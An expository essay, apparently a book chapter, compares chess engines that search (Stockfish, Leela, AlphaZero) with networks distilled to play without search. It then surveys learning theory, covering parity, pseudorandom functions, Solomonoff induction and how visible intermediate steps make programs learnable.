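Before each move, Stockfish builds a tree of possible continuations. If it looks four turns ahead, two for each player, and each position has about 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴, or about 810,000, lines of play. Stockfish estimates its winning chances at the end of each line with a small, fast network. It then works backwards, choosing the best option on its own turns and assuming the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for Stockfish. This gives each legal move a value that accounts for the opponent's best defence.

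The engine can skip most of the lines. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees a 60% chance of winning, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move with a reply that leaves only a 40% chance. It can reject the second move at once, because looking at more replies could only lower that move's value. This is called *alpha-beta pruning*. An engine that always examined the best moves first would need only about 1,800 of the 810,000 lines, and could use the time saved to look further ahead.

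AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead. For any position, each program's network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search follows promising moves down the tree to a new position, applies the network there and updates its record of how well the moves along the way have done. Each of these passes is called a *visit*. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

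To copy an engine without its search, engineers run the search in advance on many positions and train a network to predict its results. During a game, the network has to produce in one pass what the engine would find by trying out continuations.

### A network trained on Stockfish's verdicts

Ruoss and colleagues did this with Stockfish 16 and the positions from 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. They tried the two training targets described earlier, the engine's chosen move and the winning chances after each legal move, and a third, the winning chances in a position. A student trained on the third target tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest winning chances.

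The comparison used networks with 9 million weights, trained on a million games. The network that predicted the value of moves rated 492 points above the behaviour-cloned one, and the network that predicted the value of positions rated 257 above it. Part of the difference was due to the amount of data, because each position supplies only one best move but about thirty move values. When every network trained on 40 million examples, the two that predicted values were about equally strong, and both still rated about 250 points above the behaviour-cloned one. A record of the best move leaves out how much better it was than the alternatives, much as a recorded answer from a language model leaves out the probabilities of the words it didn't write.

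Giving the teacher, Stockfish, ten times as long for each evaluation made little difference to a student network of this size. Its accuracy on chess puzzles was 83.3%, compared with 84.0% with the shorter evaluations. Network size mattered more, with diminishing returns. In a tournament among programs, networks with 9, 136 and 270 million weights were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299.

The largest network, trained on the values of moves, then played blitz (games of a few minutes each) on Lichess. It earned a rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, within the grandmaster range on that site. Its rating was only 2299 in 228 games almost entirely against other programs, while its teacher's was 2713 at the setting used for labelling.

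Ruoss and colleagues describe several weaknesses:

- The network receives only the current position, so it cannot tell that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. They added a rule to catch this one move ahead, but the network still cannot plan to avoid it.
- In overwhelmingly winning positions it can drift. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as 100%, so it may switch between plans without finishing any. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from a search engine.
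- It makes occasional tactical blunders. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to other programs.
- It copes badly with unfamiliar openings. The network with 9 million weights fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places.

### Why the ratings cannot be subtracted

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a computer rating list in April 2026. The 757-point gap between Stockfish's rating and the network's 2895 doesn't measure how much weaker the network is than Stockfish, its teacher, because ratings are comparable only within a common pool of players. The list comes from games between engines at 40 moves in 15 minutes, and the 2895 comes from online blitz against people.

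Subtracting ratings earned against different opponents can be misleading, as the data from Ruoss and colleagues show. On Lichess, their network was rated 2895 from games with people, and Stockfish, given 1.5 seconds per position, was rated 2940 from games with other programs. Those ratings suggest near equality. But in a tournament that included both, the same Stockfish was rated 2935 and the network 2299. That 636-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 2.5% against Stockfish.

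The network may do better against people than against programs because people resign lost games before it has to finish them, and because programs punish its blunders more reliably. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, and that online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength.

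### The bill for leaving out the search

Labelling the positions took 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. The training compute can be estimated as for a language model. The network reads each position and move as 79 symbols. At two operations per weight per symbol, one evaluation takes about 43 billion operations, and training on one example takes three times as many. Over 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, that comes to about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Ruoss and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips. If each sustained 100 trillion operations a second, the training would have taken just under five days.

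The network takes an average of 57 milliseconds per move on one chip, compared with 1,525 for Stockfish, its teacher. At about 1.47 seconds saved per move, the total time saved equals the time spent labelling after some 520 million moves, or 13 million games of 40 moves each. This estimate is rough because the two programs run on different kinds of hardware.

The comparison also makes the network look better than it is, because its faster moves are weaker. In the same tests, Leela with a search of 400 visits took 116 milliseconds, about twice as long as the Stockfish-trained network, and rated 2858, more than 550 points higher. Leela's own network without any search took only 4 milliseconds and rated 2292. A fast network combined with a small search is therefore the better choice for the strongest play in a tenth of a second.

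### Exchanging search for training

A developer could also try to make up for the missing search by training the network for longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages, and tested those trained on the 9-by-9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to the evaluation of a single position.

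In Jones's tests, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, replacing a search of 64 positions would take about 35 times as much training (64 is about 15^1.54, and 10^1.54 is about 35). That can be worthwhile for a program that plays a very large number of games. Replacing a search of 100,000 positions would take about 18,000 times as much training, if the rate held that far beyond the sizes Jones tested.

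Jones had expected search compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests the key difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might come up.

Hex on a board of this size is also an unusually easy case. The best programs matched perfect play, so a well-trained network can do the same with little or no search. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the Elo rating by about 500 points until programs approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros later found similar growth with training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Nobody has shown that more training can replace Stockfish's much larger searches in chess.

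### The same network with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search adds is to test the same network with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela. Two papers from autumn 2026 add more cases. *CHSM8* reports on ChessLFM, a small chess model, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a program that learned from games against itself on limited hardware. For Go, figures are available from 2017, when David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero.

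| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Gain | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | 314 | 30 times the time per move |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 566 | 400 visits |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 693 | 400 visits |
| Self-play program (2026) | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 | 100,000 visits |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | 5185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds per move |

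Only the differences within a row are meaningful, because the ratings come from different pools. A search of a few hundred visits added 550 to 700 points, and large searches added well over a thousand. Each additional visit adds less than the one before. In the self-play program, going from 10,000 visits to 100,000 added only 137 points.

Even so, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was within 100 Elo points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European Go champion in 2015. A network can learn a lot of skill from searches that its developers run during training.

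The 2026 self-play program was also distilled into a much smaller student. With 100,000 visits, the student rated 2873, which is 378 points below its teacher with the same amount of search but 1,215 above the teacher without search. Removing the search therefore weakened the program far more than copying its network imperfectly did.

Search-free networks have improved since 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for Leela with 191 million weights and an internal structure that follows the geometry of the board. It was trained on Leela's own games, rather than on Stockfish's evaluations, to predict how often the search had visited each move. Its rating was 2374 when it chose its move in a single pass and 2466 when it compared the positions after every legal move. On the same scale, the network from Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299. A single pass of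 the new network took about a fiftieth of the operations that the older one needs for a move.

Both tournaments include that network, so it can be used to make a rough comparison with Stockfish. At a rating of 2466, the Leela network would score about 20% against Stockfish at the labelling setting and 6% against Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position. With Leela's full search, the same network made the program over 100 points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

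*CHSM8* rates strong search-free models, including a Leela-related model trained to predict human moves, between 2230 and 2580. These ratings are unreliable because they come from 1,000 games by each model against a single weakened version of Stockfish. Two of the paper's own search-free models scored about 1900 by this method, yet they won their matches against ChessLFM with search, which scored 2001. So a well-trained network without search can beat a worse network that uses it.

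### Where the missing search shows

Forced checkmates show most directly how a network's accuracy falls as the required calculation grows. Miłosz and colleagues tested the strongest network that the Leela project has released, choosing its move in one pass. It had to find a winning move at every turn:

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
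| 5 | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because they offer more chances to go wrong, and partly because the first move is harder to find. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. The network solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four, so if the positions that arise are typical mates in four, it must find the first move in about 58.0/77.2, or 75%, of mates in five. The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two.

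The network solved 93.9% of puzzles overall, but only 60% of those that Lichess rates at 2400 or more. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to strength in whole games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8% but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. Puzzles usually have one spectacular solution, while most positions in a game need a sound, unremarkable move.

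In some positions the network's judgement is better than the search's. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives the example of a *fortress*, where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent cannot make progress. A search finds no refutation of the stronger side's plans, only endless harmless moves. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as clearly winning for the stronger side. A Leela network gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its probability on the only move that held the draw. A permanently blocked position is the kind of pattern that a network can recognise without calculating. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate a strength, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

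Imitation also works less well in unusual positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a behaviour-cloned network with 270 million weights on the data from Ruoss and colleagues, after removing all positions with pieces that a player can get only by promoting a pawn, such as a second queen. On ordinary test positions, the network always chose a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On positions with such pieces, 97% of its moves were legal and 30% matched Stockfish's. On invented boards with up to 15 knights, 90% were legal and 2% matched.

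The network's knowledge of how the pieces move therefore carried over to new situations, but much of its skill in choosing between moves did not. Whole games against weakened versions of Stockfish showed the same pattern. The network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, having lost about 240 points relative to its opponents. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king.

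On Lichess, though, it was rated about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on remembered openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides. Stockfish calculates its moves in the new position as it would in any other, and is handicapped much less.

### Calculation inside a forward pass

A network might use its layers to carry out a short search within a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in a Leela network. They found that altering the network's internal values for a single square had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move when that square was involved in a later move of the best line. They also found components that carry information between those squares. In positions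 with a single clear best line, a simple program could use the internal values to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces in a chess network of positions up to seven moves ahead and of more than one line of play, although how much the network looked ahead varied greatly with the position. This falls far short of Stockfish's search, which can follow any line that seems important for as long as time allows. A network's number of layers limits how many steps of calculation it can do in sequence.

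Other errors occur when a network's last layers replace the right move with a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that a Leela network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first partway through but not at the end. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these cases, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%. Signs of look-ahead were present in these positions much as in puzzles the network solved.

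Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the internal values near the end of the pass so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. They also ran the search that had produced the training data on the 8,648 positions, and it put 93% of its visits on the right move. Training on the search's output for these positions would therefore have shown the network the solution, but positions like these were probably missing from the training games, where caution usually works better.

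Without search, a network can prefer another move even when it has an immediate checkmate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where a queen move gives checkmate. The network that solves 99.9% of mates in one gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. They found that the network overrated defensive considerations around the pawn on g2, which pushed it towards a more cautious move. A two-turn search would have chosen the checkmate, because it compares the results of the two moves.

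A network loses strength without search for two reasons. Some positions need more calculation than one forward pass can do, and in others the network calculates the answer and then discards it. Better training can reduce the second kind of loss. Miłosz and colleagues trained the network through self-play without search for about 2,000 steps, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Its rating rose by at most about 17 points, so most of the gap to a searching program remained.

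### What people have learned from the programs

People can study a program's moves, even though they cannot copy its weights or search millions of positions. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of such study in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to compare the estimated chances of winning after each move with those after the move the program would have chosen, which required evaluating 58 billion game patterns.

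The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 and strong programs became available for study. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs encouraged players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

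The study's evidence is a matter of timing, as with the rise in chess draws after 2020 described earlier, and it has no record of which players trained with a program. It also measures the quality of moves with a program similar to the ones the players studied, so a professional who memorises a program's openings will score better even without understanding them. The moves are probably better too, though, since these programs beat every human.

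Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested teaching directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal values that distinguished the lines its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples. For each of these, they picked positions where the pattern strongly influenced AlphaZero's choice.

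Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions without help. They then studied positions together with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated, and afterward chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first. No one explained the concepts to them, so they had to learn them from examples, as a network does in distillation.

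Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice with AlphaZero's style, and agreement in selected positions doesn't show that they would win more games. The players could also calculate ahead, unlike the search-free networks. Once a grandmaster has learned to consider an unfamiliar kind of move, such as giving up a piece for a lasting advantage, they can check whether it works in the position on the board.

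## Why are some programs hard to learn from their outputs, and how far do visible steps help?

A student that copies a chess engine's moves improves gradually, and even a rough copy plays reasonable chess. Some other programs have no such halfway stage. Their outputs contain more than enough information to identify the program, but no known method can do so in a practical amount of time.

Learning a program from its outputs takes both examples and computation. The learner needs enough examples to rule out every program except the right one and those very close to it, and enough computation to find a program that remains. Classical learning theory concentrates on the number of examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the theory's central theorem ignores running time, and that the simplest learner that achieves the guarantee searches through every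 possible rule for one that fits.

### Ten hidden bits

Suppose the teacher reads 100 random bits but uses only ten of them, always in the same positions. It outputs the *parity* of those ten bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The student has to work out which positions matter from the inputs and outputs.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³, or 2⁴⁴, ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so 44 bits are enough to identify one choice. A wrong choice predicts the output correctly only half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices and thus supplies about one bit. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong choice remains is about one in a thousand.

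The student could find the right candidate by testing them all. At a billion candidates a second, the time depends enormously on how many positions the teacher uses:

| Hidden positions (of 100) | Candidates | Information needed | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 17 bits | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 bits | 5 hours |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 69 bits | 17,000 years |
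| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 96 bits | 3 trillion years |

From ten hidden positions to fifty, the information needed roughly doubles, while the search takes nearly six quadrillion times as long.

Improving a guess gradually doesn't work either. A guess with nine positions right and one wrong predicts the output correctly half the time, no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, relies on such small improvements. It averages over many examples to estimate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss.

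These averages reveal little. If the output is written as +1 or −1, the informative part of the estimate for each weight is the average of the output multiplied by a number that depends on the input. When these numbers lie between −1 and 1, Parseval's theorem implies that the squares of the averages for all possible choices of ten positions add up to at most 1. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ choices, so a typical average is no larger than about one in four million. Distinguishing it from random variation takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ examples, as many as there are candidates. In 1993 Michael Kearns developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory of learners that use only averages, and the resulting limits on learning parity do not depend on any unproven assumption. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues observed that networks can still learn parities of a few hidden bits, but the number of training steps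 rose steeply with each additional bit.

### Solving for the hidden bits

A student that treats parity as algebra can avoid the search. Give each position an unknown that is 1 if the teacher uses it and 0 if not. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With only three positions and unknowns a, b and c, suppose the examples are:

- Input 110, output 1, so a + b = 1.
- Input 011, output 1, so b + c = 1.
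- Input 111, output 0, so a + b + c = 0.

Adding the first and third equations cancels a and b and leaves c = 1. The second equation then gives b = 0 and the first gives a = 1, so the teacher uses the first and third positions. This method is called *Gaussian elimination*. For 100 positions, 110 random examples are almost always enough, and the calculation takes about a million simple steps, however many positions the teacher uses. The method works because it combines individual examples exactly, which a learner that only averages cannot do.

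If a random 10% of the outputs are wrong, the number of examples needed barely changes. Each example still carries about 0.53 bits, so roughly 83 examples are enough in principle to identify the ten positions. But elimination combines equations, and their errors with them. With 100 unknowns, each solved value depends on about 50 outputs. The sum of 50 such outputs is correct with probability (1 + 0.8⁵⁰)/2, or 50.0007%, so the solution is practically random.

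The student could instead pick 100 examples at random, solve them as if they were all correct, and check the solution against the rest. About one attempt in 38,000 would succeed, and a computer could make that many in under a minute. But with 1,000 positions, only about one attempt in 6 × 10⁴⁵ would succeed. In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method whose running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of positions. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no method is much faster.

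### Programs designed to be unpredictable

Noise makes parity hard to learn, but a program can be hard to learn even if its outputs contain no errors. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build one from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast procedure that stretches a short random number into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. The program starts from a secret 128-bit key and works as follows:

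1. Apply the generator to the current 128 bits, which gives a left half and a right half.
2. Read the next bit of the input. Keep the left half if it is 0 and the right half if it is 1.
3. Repeat until the input runs out, then output one bit of what is left.

The program is short and runs the generator only 128 times for a 128-bit input, yet its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A learner that could study some outputs and then predict new ones 60% of the time could distinguish the program from a truly random source, where nobody can exceed 50%. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that any way of distinguishing the two would also break the generator.

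The key is hard to find even if the learner can choose the inputs, so questioning the teacher, as in DAgger, does not help. About 140 outputs are enough to determine the key, but there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take 11 trillion years.

In 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this to simpler kinds of program using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. A student can therefore make any number of examples by encrypting random bits and pairing each encrypted message with its contents. If the student could learn from these to read new messages, it would have broken the encryption. Logical formulas, simple state machines and shallow neural networks of modest size can all do the decryption. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can do even slightly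 better than guessing on every program of these kinds.

### What these arguments assume

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's argument requires only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Later work showed that any one-way function can be used to build the generator. Kearns and Valiant relied on the difficulty of particular problems, such as breaking the RSA cipher or factoring large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could solve these, so their result applies only to learners on ordinary computers.

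Assuming that a particular problem is hard is riskier, as events in November 2026 showed. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that AI found a quantum algorithm for two problems that underlie some of the main ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is apparently too slow to use, but the problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The general argument still holds unless every candidate for a one-way function fails.

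That would happen if P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. A learner could then find a short program that fits the examples, because checking the fit is easy. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP are different, but doubts that anyone will prove it in his lifetime. Even a proof would not establish that learning is hard, because P ≠ NP would mean only that some cases are hard, whereas a secret key must be hard to find in nearly every case. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) discusses a result showing that if NP problems are easy on average, a learner can do almost as well as the best rule in a given class, even when no rule fits perfectly.

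Other learning results relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable conditions can be true. Under the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows as n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes this result. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently. Neither algorithm makes random choices, so both also refute the version of the hypothesis that covers methods that do.

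*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) summarises a bound by Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan that that version had supported. The bound concerned decision trees and formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which are lists of alternatives such as "a and b, or c and not d". For a rule of size s on n variables, it ruled out learners that take about n^(log log s) steps and express their answer as a DNF formula. The bound no longer has that support, although it may still be true.

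In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many results based on the exponential time hypothesis survive under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Under the weaker hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. With a million variables and ε = 0.01, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 871,000. But the weaker hypothesis does not rule out algorithms that reduce the exponent by only a logarithmic factor, so a bound as delicate as that of Koch and colleagues needs a new proof.

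Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz give another argument that DNF formulas are hard to learn, which assumes that it is hard to prove that random formulas have no solution. The new algorithms are far too slow to threaten that assumption. But *On Learning vs. Refutation* notes that even the strongest plausible version of the assumption gives a lower bound on running time far below that of the best known learner.

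The refutation doesn't weaken the cryptographic results either. Finding a 128-bit key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

### The best possible learner

With unlimited computing power, a student could learn all of these programs. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner, now called *Solomonoff induction*, that considers every possible program. It gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. It predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions, then lowers the weight of programs that predicted badly.

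Suppose the shortest program for the source is K bits long. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit and square it. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squares, over an unlimited number of predictions, is at most

(ln 2)/2 × K

The ideal learner gives the true program a weight of at least 2^(−K), so it assigns any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability the true program does. Its total −log P penalty can therefore exceed the true program's by at most K × ln 2. At each step, the squared difference between their predicted probabilities is at most half the expected excess penalty, so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most ½ × K × ln 2.

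For a program of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 347. If the program makes no random choices, a 50–50 guess has a squared error of 0.25, so the learner can make at most about 1,400 predictions that bad. This holds even for a program with a secret key.

Nobody can run this learner, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, can be run. It runs all programs side by side, giving a program of length L about 2^(−L) of the time, and stops when one passes a test, such as reproducing all of the teacher's recorded outputs. If a program of length L passes after t steps, the search takes about 2^L × t steps.

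If testing the right program takes a microsecond, a 40-bit program takes about 13 days to find, and a 100-bit program takes 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Even a small useful program is thousands of bits long. The length depends on the programming language, so a student that already has suitable building blocks has fewer bits to guess, but each of those bits still doubles the search time.

### Parity one step at a time

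Visible steps let the student look for one small piece of the program at a time. Suppose the teacher in the parity example writes down a running total as it goes through its ten positions in order, where 1 + 1 again counts as 0. The first number it writes is a copy of one input bit. Each later number is the previous total plus one more bit, which turns the parity of ten bits into a chain of two-bit sums.

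There are 100 candidates for the position at each step, or 1,000 over all ten steps, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ without the steps. About 17 examples are enough to identify all ten positions with better than 99% probability, since the chance that any wrong candidate still fits every example is at most 1,000/2¹⁷. The student can also make partial progress, because it can confirm the third position before it has found the fourth.

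Noise is no longer a serious obstacle when the running totals are written out. If each written total is wrong 10% of the time, the right position matches the change from one total to the next 82% of the time, while any other position matches it half the time. A few hundred examples make the difference obvious, and a learner that can only compute averages can detect it.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Noam Wies and colleagues proved that training on intermediate results helps neural networks learn by gradient descent. Their task was to find the parity of half of d input bits. When the training data included the intermediate results, the number of weight updates needed to reach any chosen accuracy grew as a power of d. Without those results, the network was almost certain to do little better than guessing unless the number of updates grew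 exponentially with d.

Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) extended the idea beyond parity. Malach proved that a simple model, which chooses each token using a weighted sum of the earlier text, can approximate any function that a program can compute efficiently, if the training text includes the program's steps. Much of a language model's power might therefore come from writing text step by step rather than from the complexity of a single pass.

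### How many examples do the steps save?

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, separated the effect of visible steps on the two costs. In their model, a fixed rule reads the text so far and writes the next token, and after T tokens the last one is the answer. The student knows a class of possible rules. If the class contains |F| rules, then

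number of examples = (2/e) × [log |F| + log(1/δ)]

is enough for an error rate of at most e, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1.7 × 10¹³ rules, a 1% error rate and δ = 0.05, this gives about 6,700. That is far more than the 54 in the parity example because the formula also covers classes where a wrong rule is right almost every time. The number is the same whether the student sees the steps or only the answers, and it doesn't depend on T.

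Visible steps can reduce the number of examples needed when the class is infinite. The size of such a class is measured by its *VC dimension*, D, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the program runs for T steps, the number of examples grows as D × T in the worst case when the steps are hidden, but as D × log T when they are visible. For D = 100 and T = 1,000, Joshi and colleagues prove that for some classes, a student who sees fewer than 50,000 answers and none of the steps will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With visible steps, D × log T is about 700, before multiplying by a factor that depends on the desired accuracy.

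The saving arises because a record of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 examples of the same rule. Foster and colleagues' bound on behaviour cloning also depended on using one rule throughout. Malach's analysis instead allowed a different rule at each step, and the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, T.

Joshi and colleagues also show that if a student can efficiently find a rule that fits single steps, it can efficiently learn the whole task from visible steps. When the steps are hidden, the student may be unable to learn the task efficiently, even for rules as simple as comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. They construct a class of simple rules that can express any computation and that a student can learn efficiently when the steps are visible.

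In their model, the student only has to get the final answer right. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as failure. That test suits a student that must reproduce a calculation, but it is too strict for one that can detect and correct its mistakes.

### Experiments with copied searches

In 2022 Mengjiao Yang and colleagues applied step copying to planning programs, under the name *procedure cloning*. In a maze, for example, the teacher searches outwards from one point until it connects start and goal. Procedure cloning trains the student to predict the intermediate results of the search and then the move, whereas behaviour cloning trains it to predict only the move. In tests on navigation, simulated robot arms and simple video games, students trained by procedure cloning handled unseen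 layouts much better than those trained by behaviour cloning.

Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on a larger scale in 2024 with a model called Searchformer. The teacher was A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of positions to explore and estimates how far each is from the goal. Its records listed every position it added to the list or finished exploring, with the distance from the start and the estimated distance to the goal. The student learned to write a record like this, followed by a plan.

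The final model, Searchformer, found a shortest solution to 93.7% of new puzzles from Sokoban, a game where a player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained to write only the solution did much worse, even when they were five to ten times larger and had ten times as many training examples. After further training on its own shorter searches, Searchformer used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*. Training records that included the search were much longer than bare solutions, so the reduction in training text was smaller than the reduction in puzzles.

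A student may not always need to write the steps once it has learned the task. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained the small language model GPT-2 to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The model eventually multiplied nine-digit numbers without them, with up to 99% accuracy. When it was trained on answers alone from the start, it could not multiply numbers longer than four digits. The network could therefore do the longer calculation in its forward passes, but training on answers alone had not produced the weights for it.

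### When the teacher hides its steps

A teacher that shows only some of its steps can still leave difficult gaps. If the parity teacher writes its running total only after the fifth and tenth positions, the student has to find each group of five positions all at once. Each group has about 75 million candidates, far fewer than the 17 trillion with no steps shown but far more than the 100 per step in the full record. Explanations written afterwards, like Tang and colleagues' chess commentaries, can also leave gaps. Companies sometimes withhold the steps. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

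A student that isn't shown the steps can invent its own and keep those that lead to the right answer. This works when a correct answer is good evidence that the reasoning was sound. With parity, unsound steps still produce the right bit half the time, so the student learns almost nothing from a single success. The approach is more likely to work for longer answers, such as a number or a working program, because they are much harder to get right by accident.

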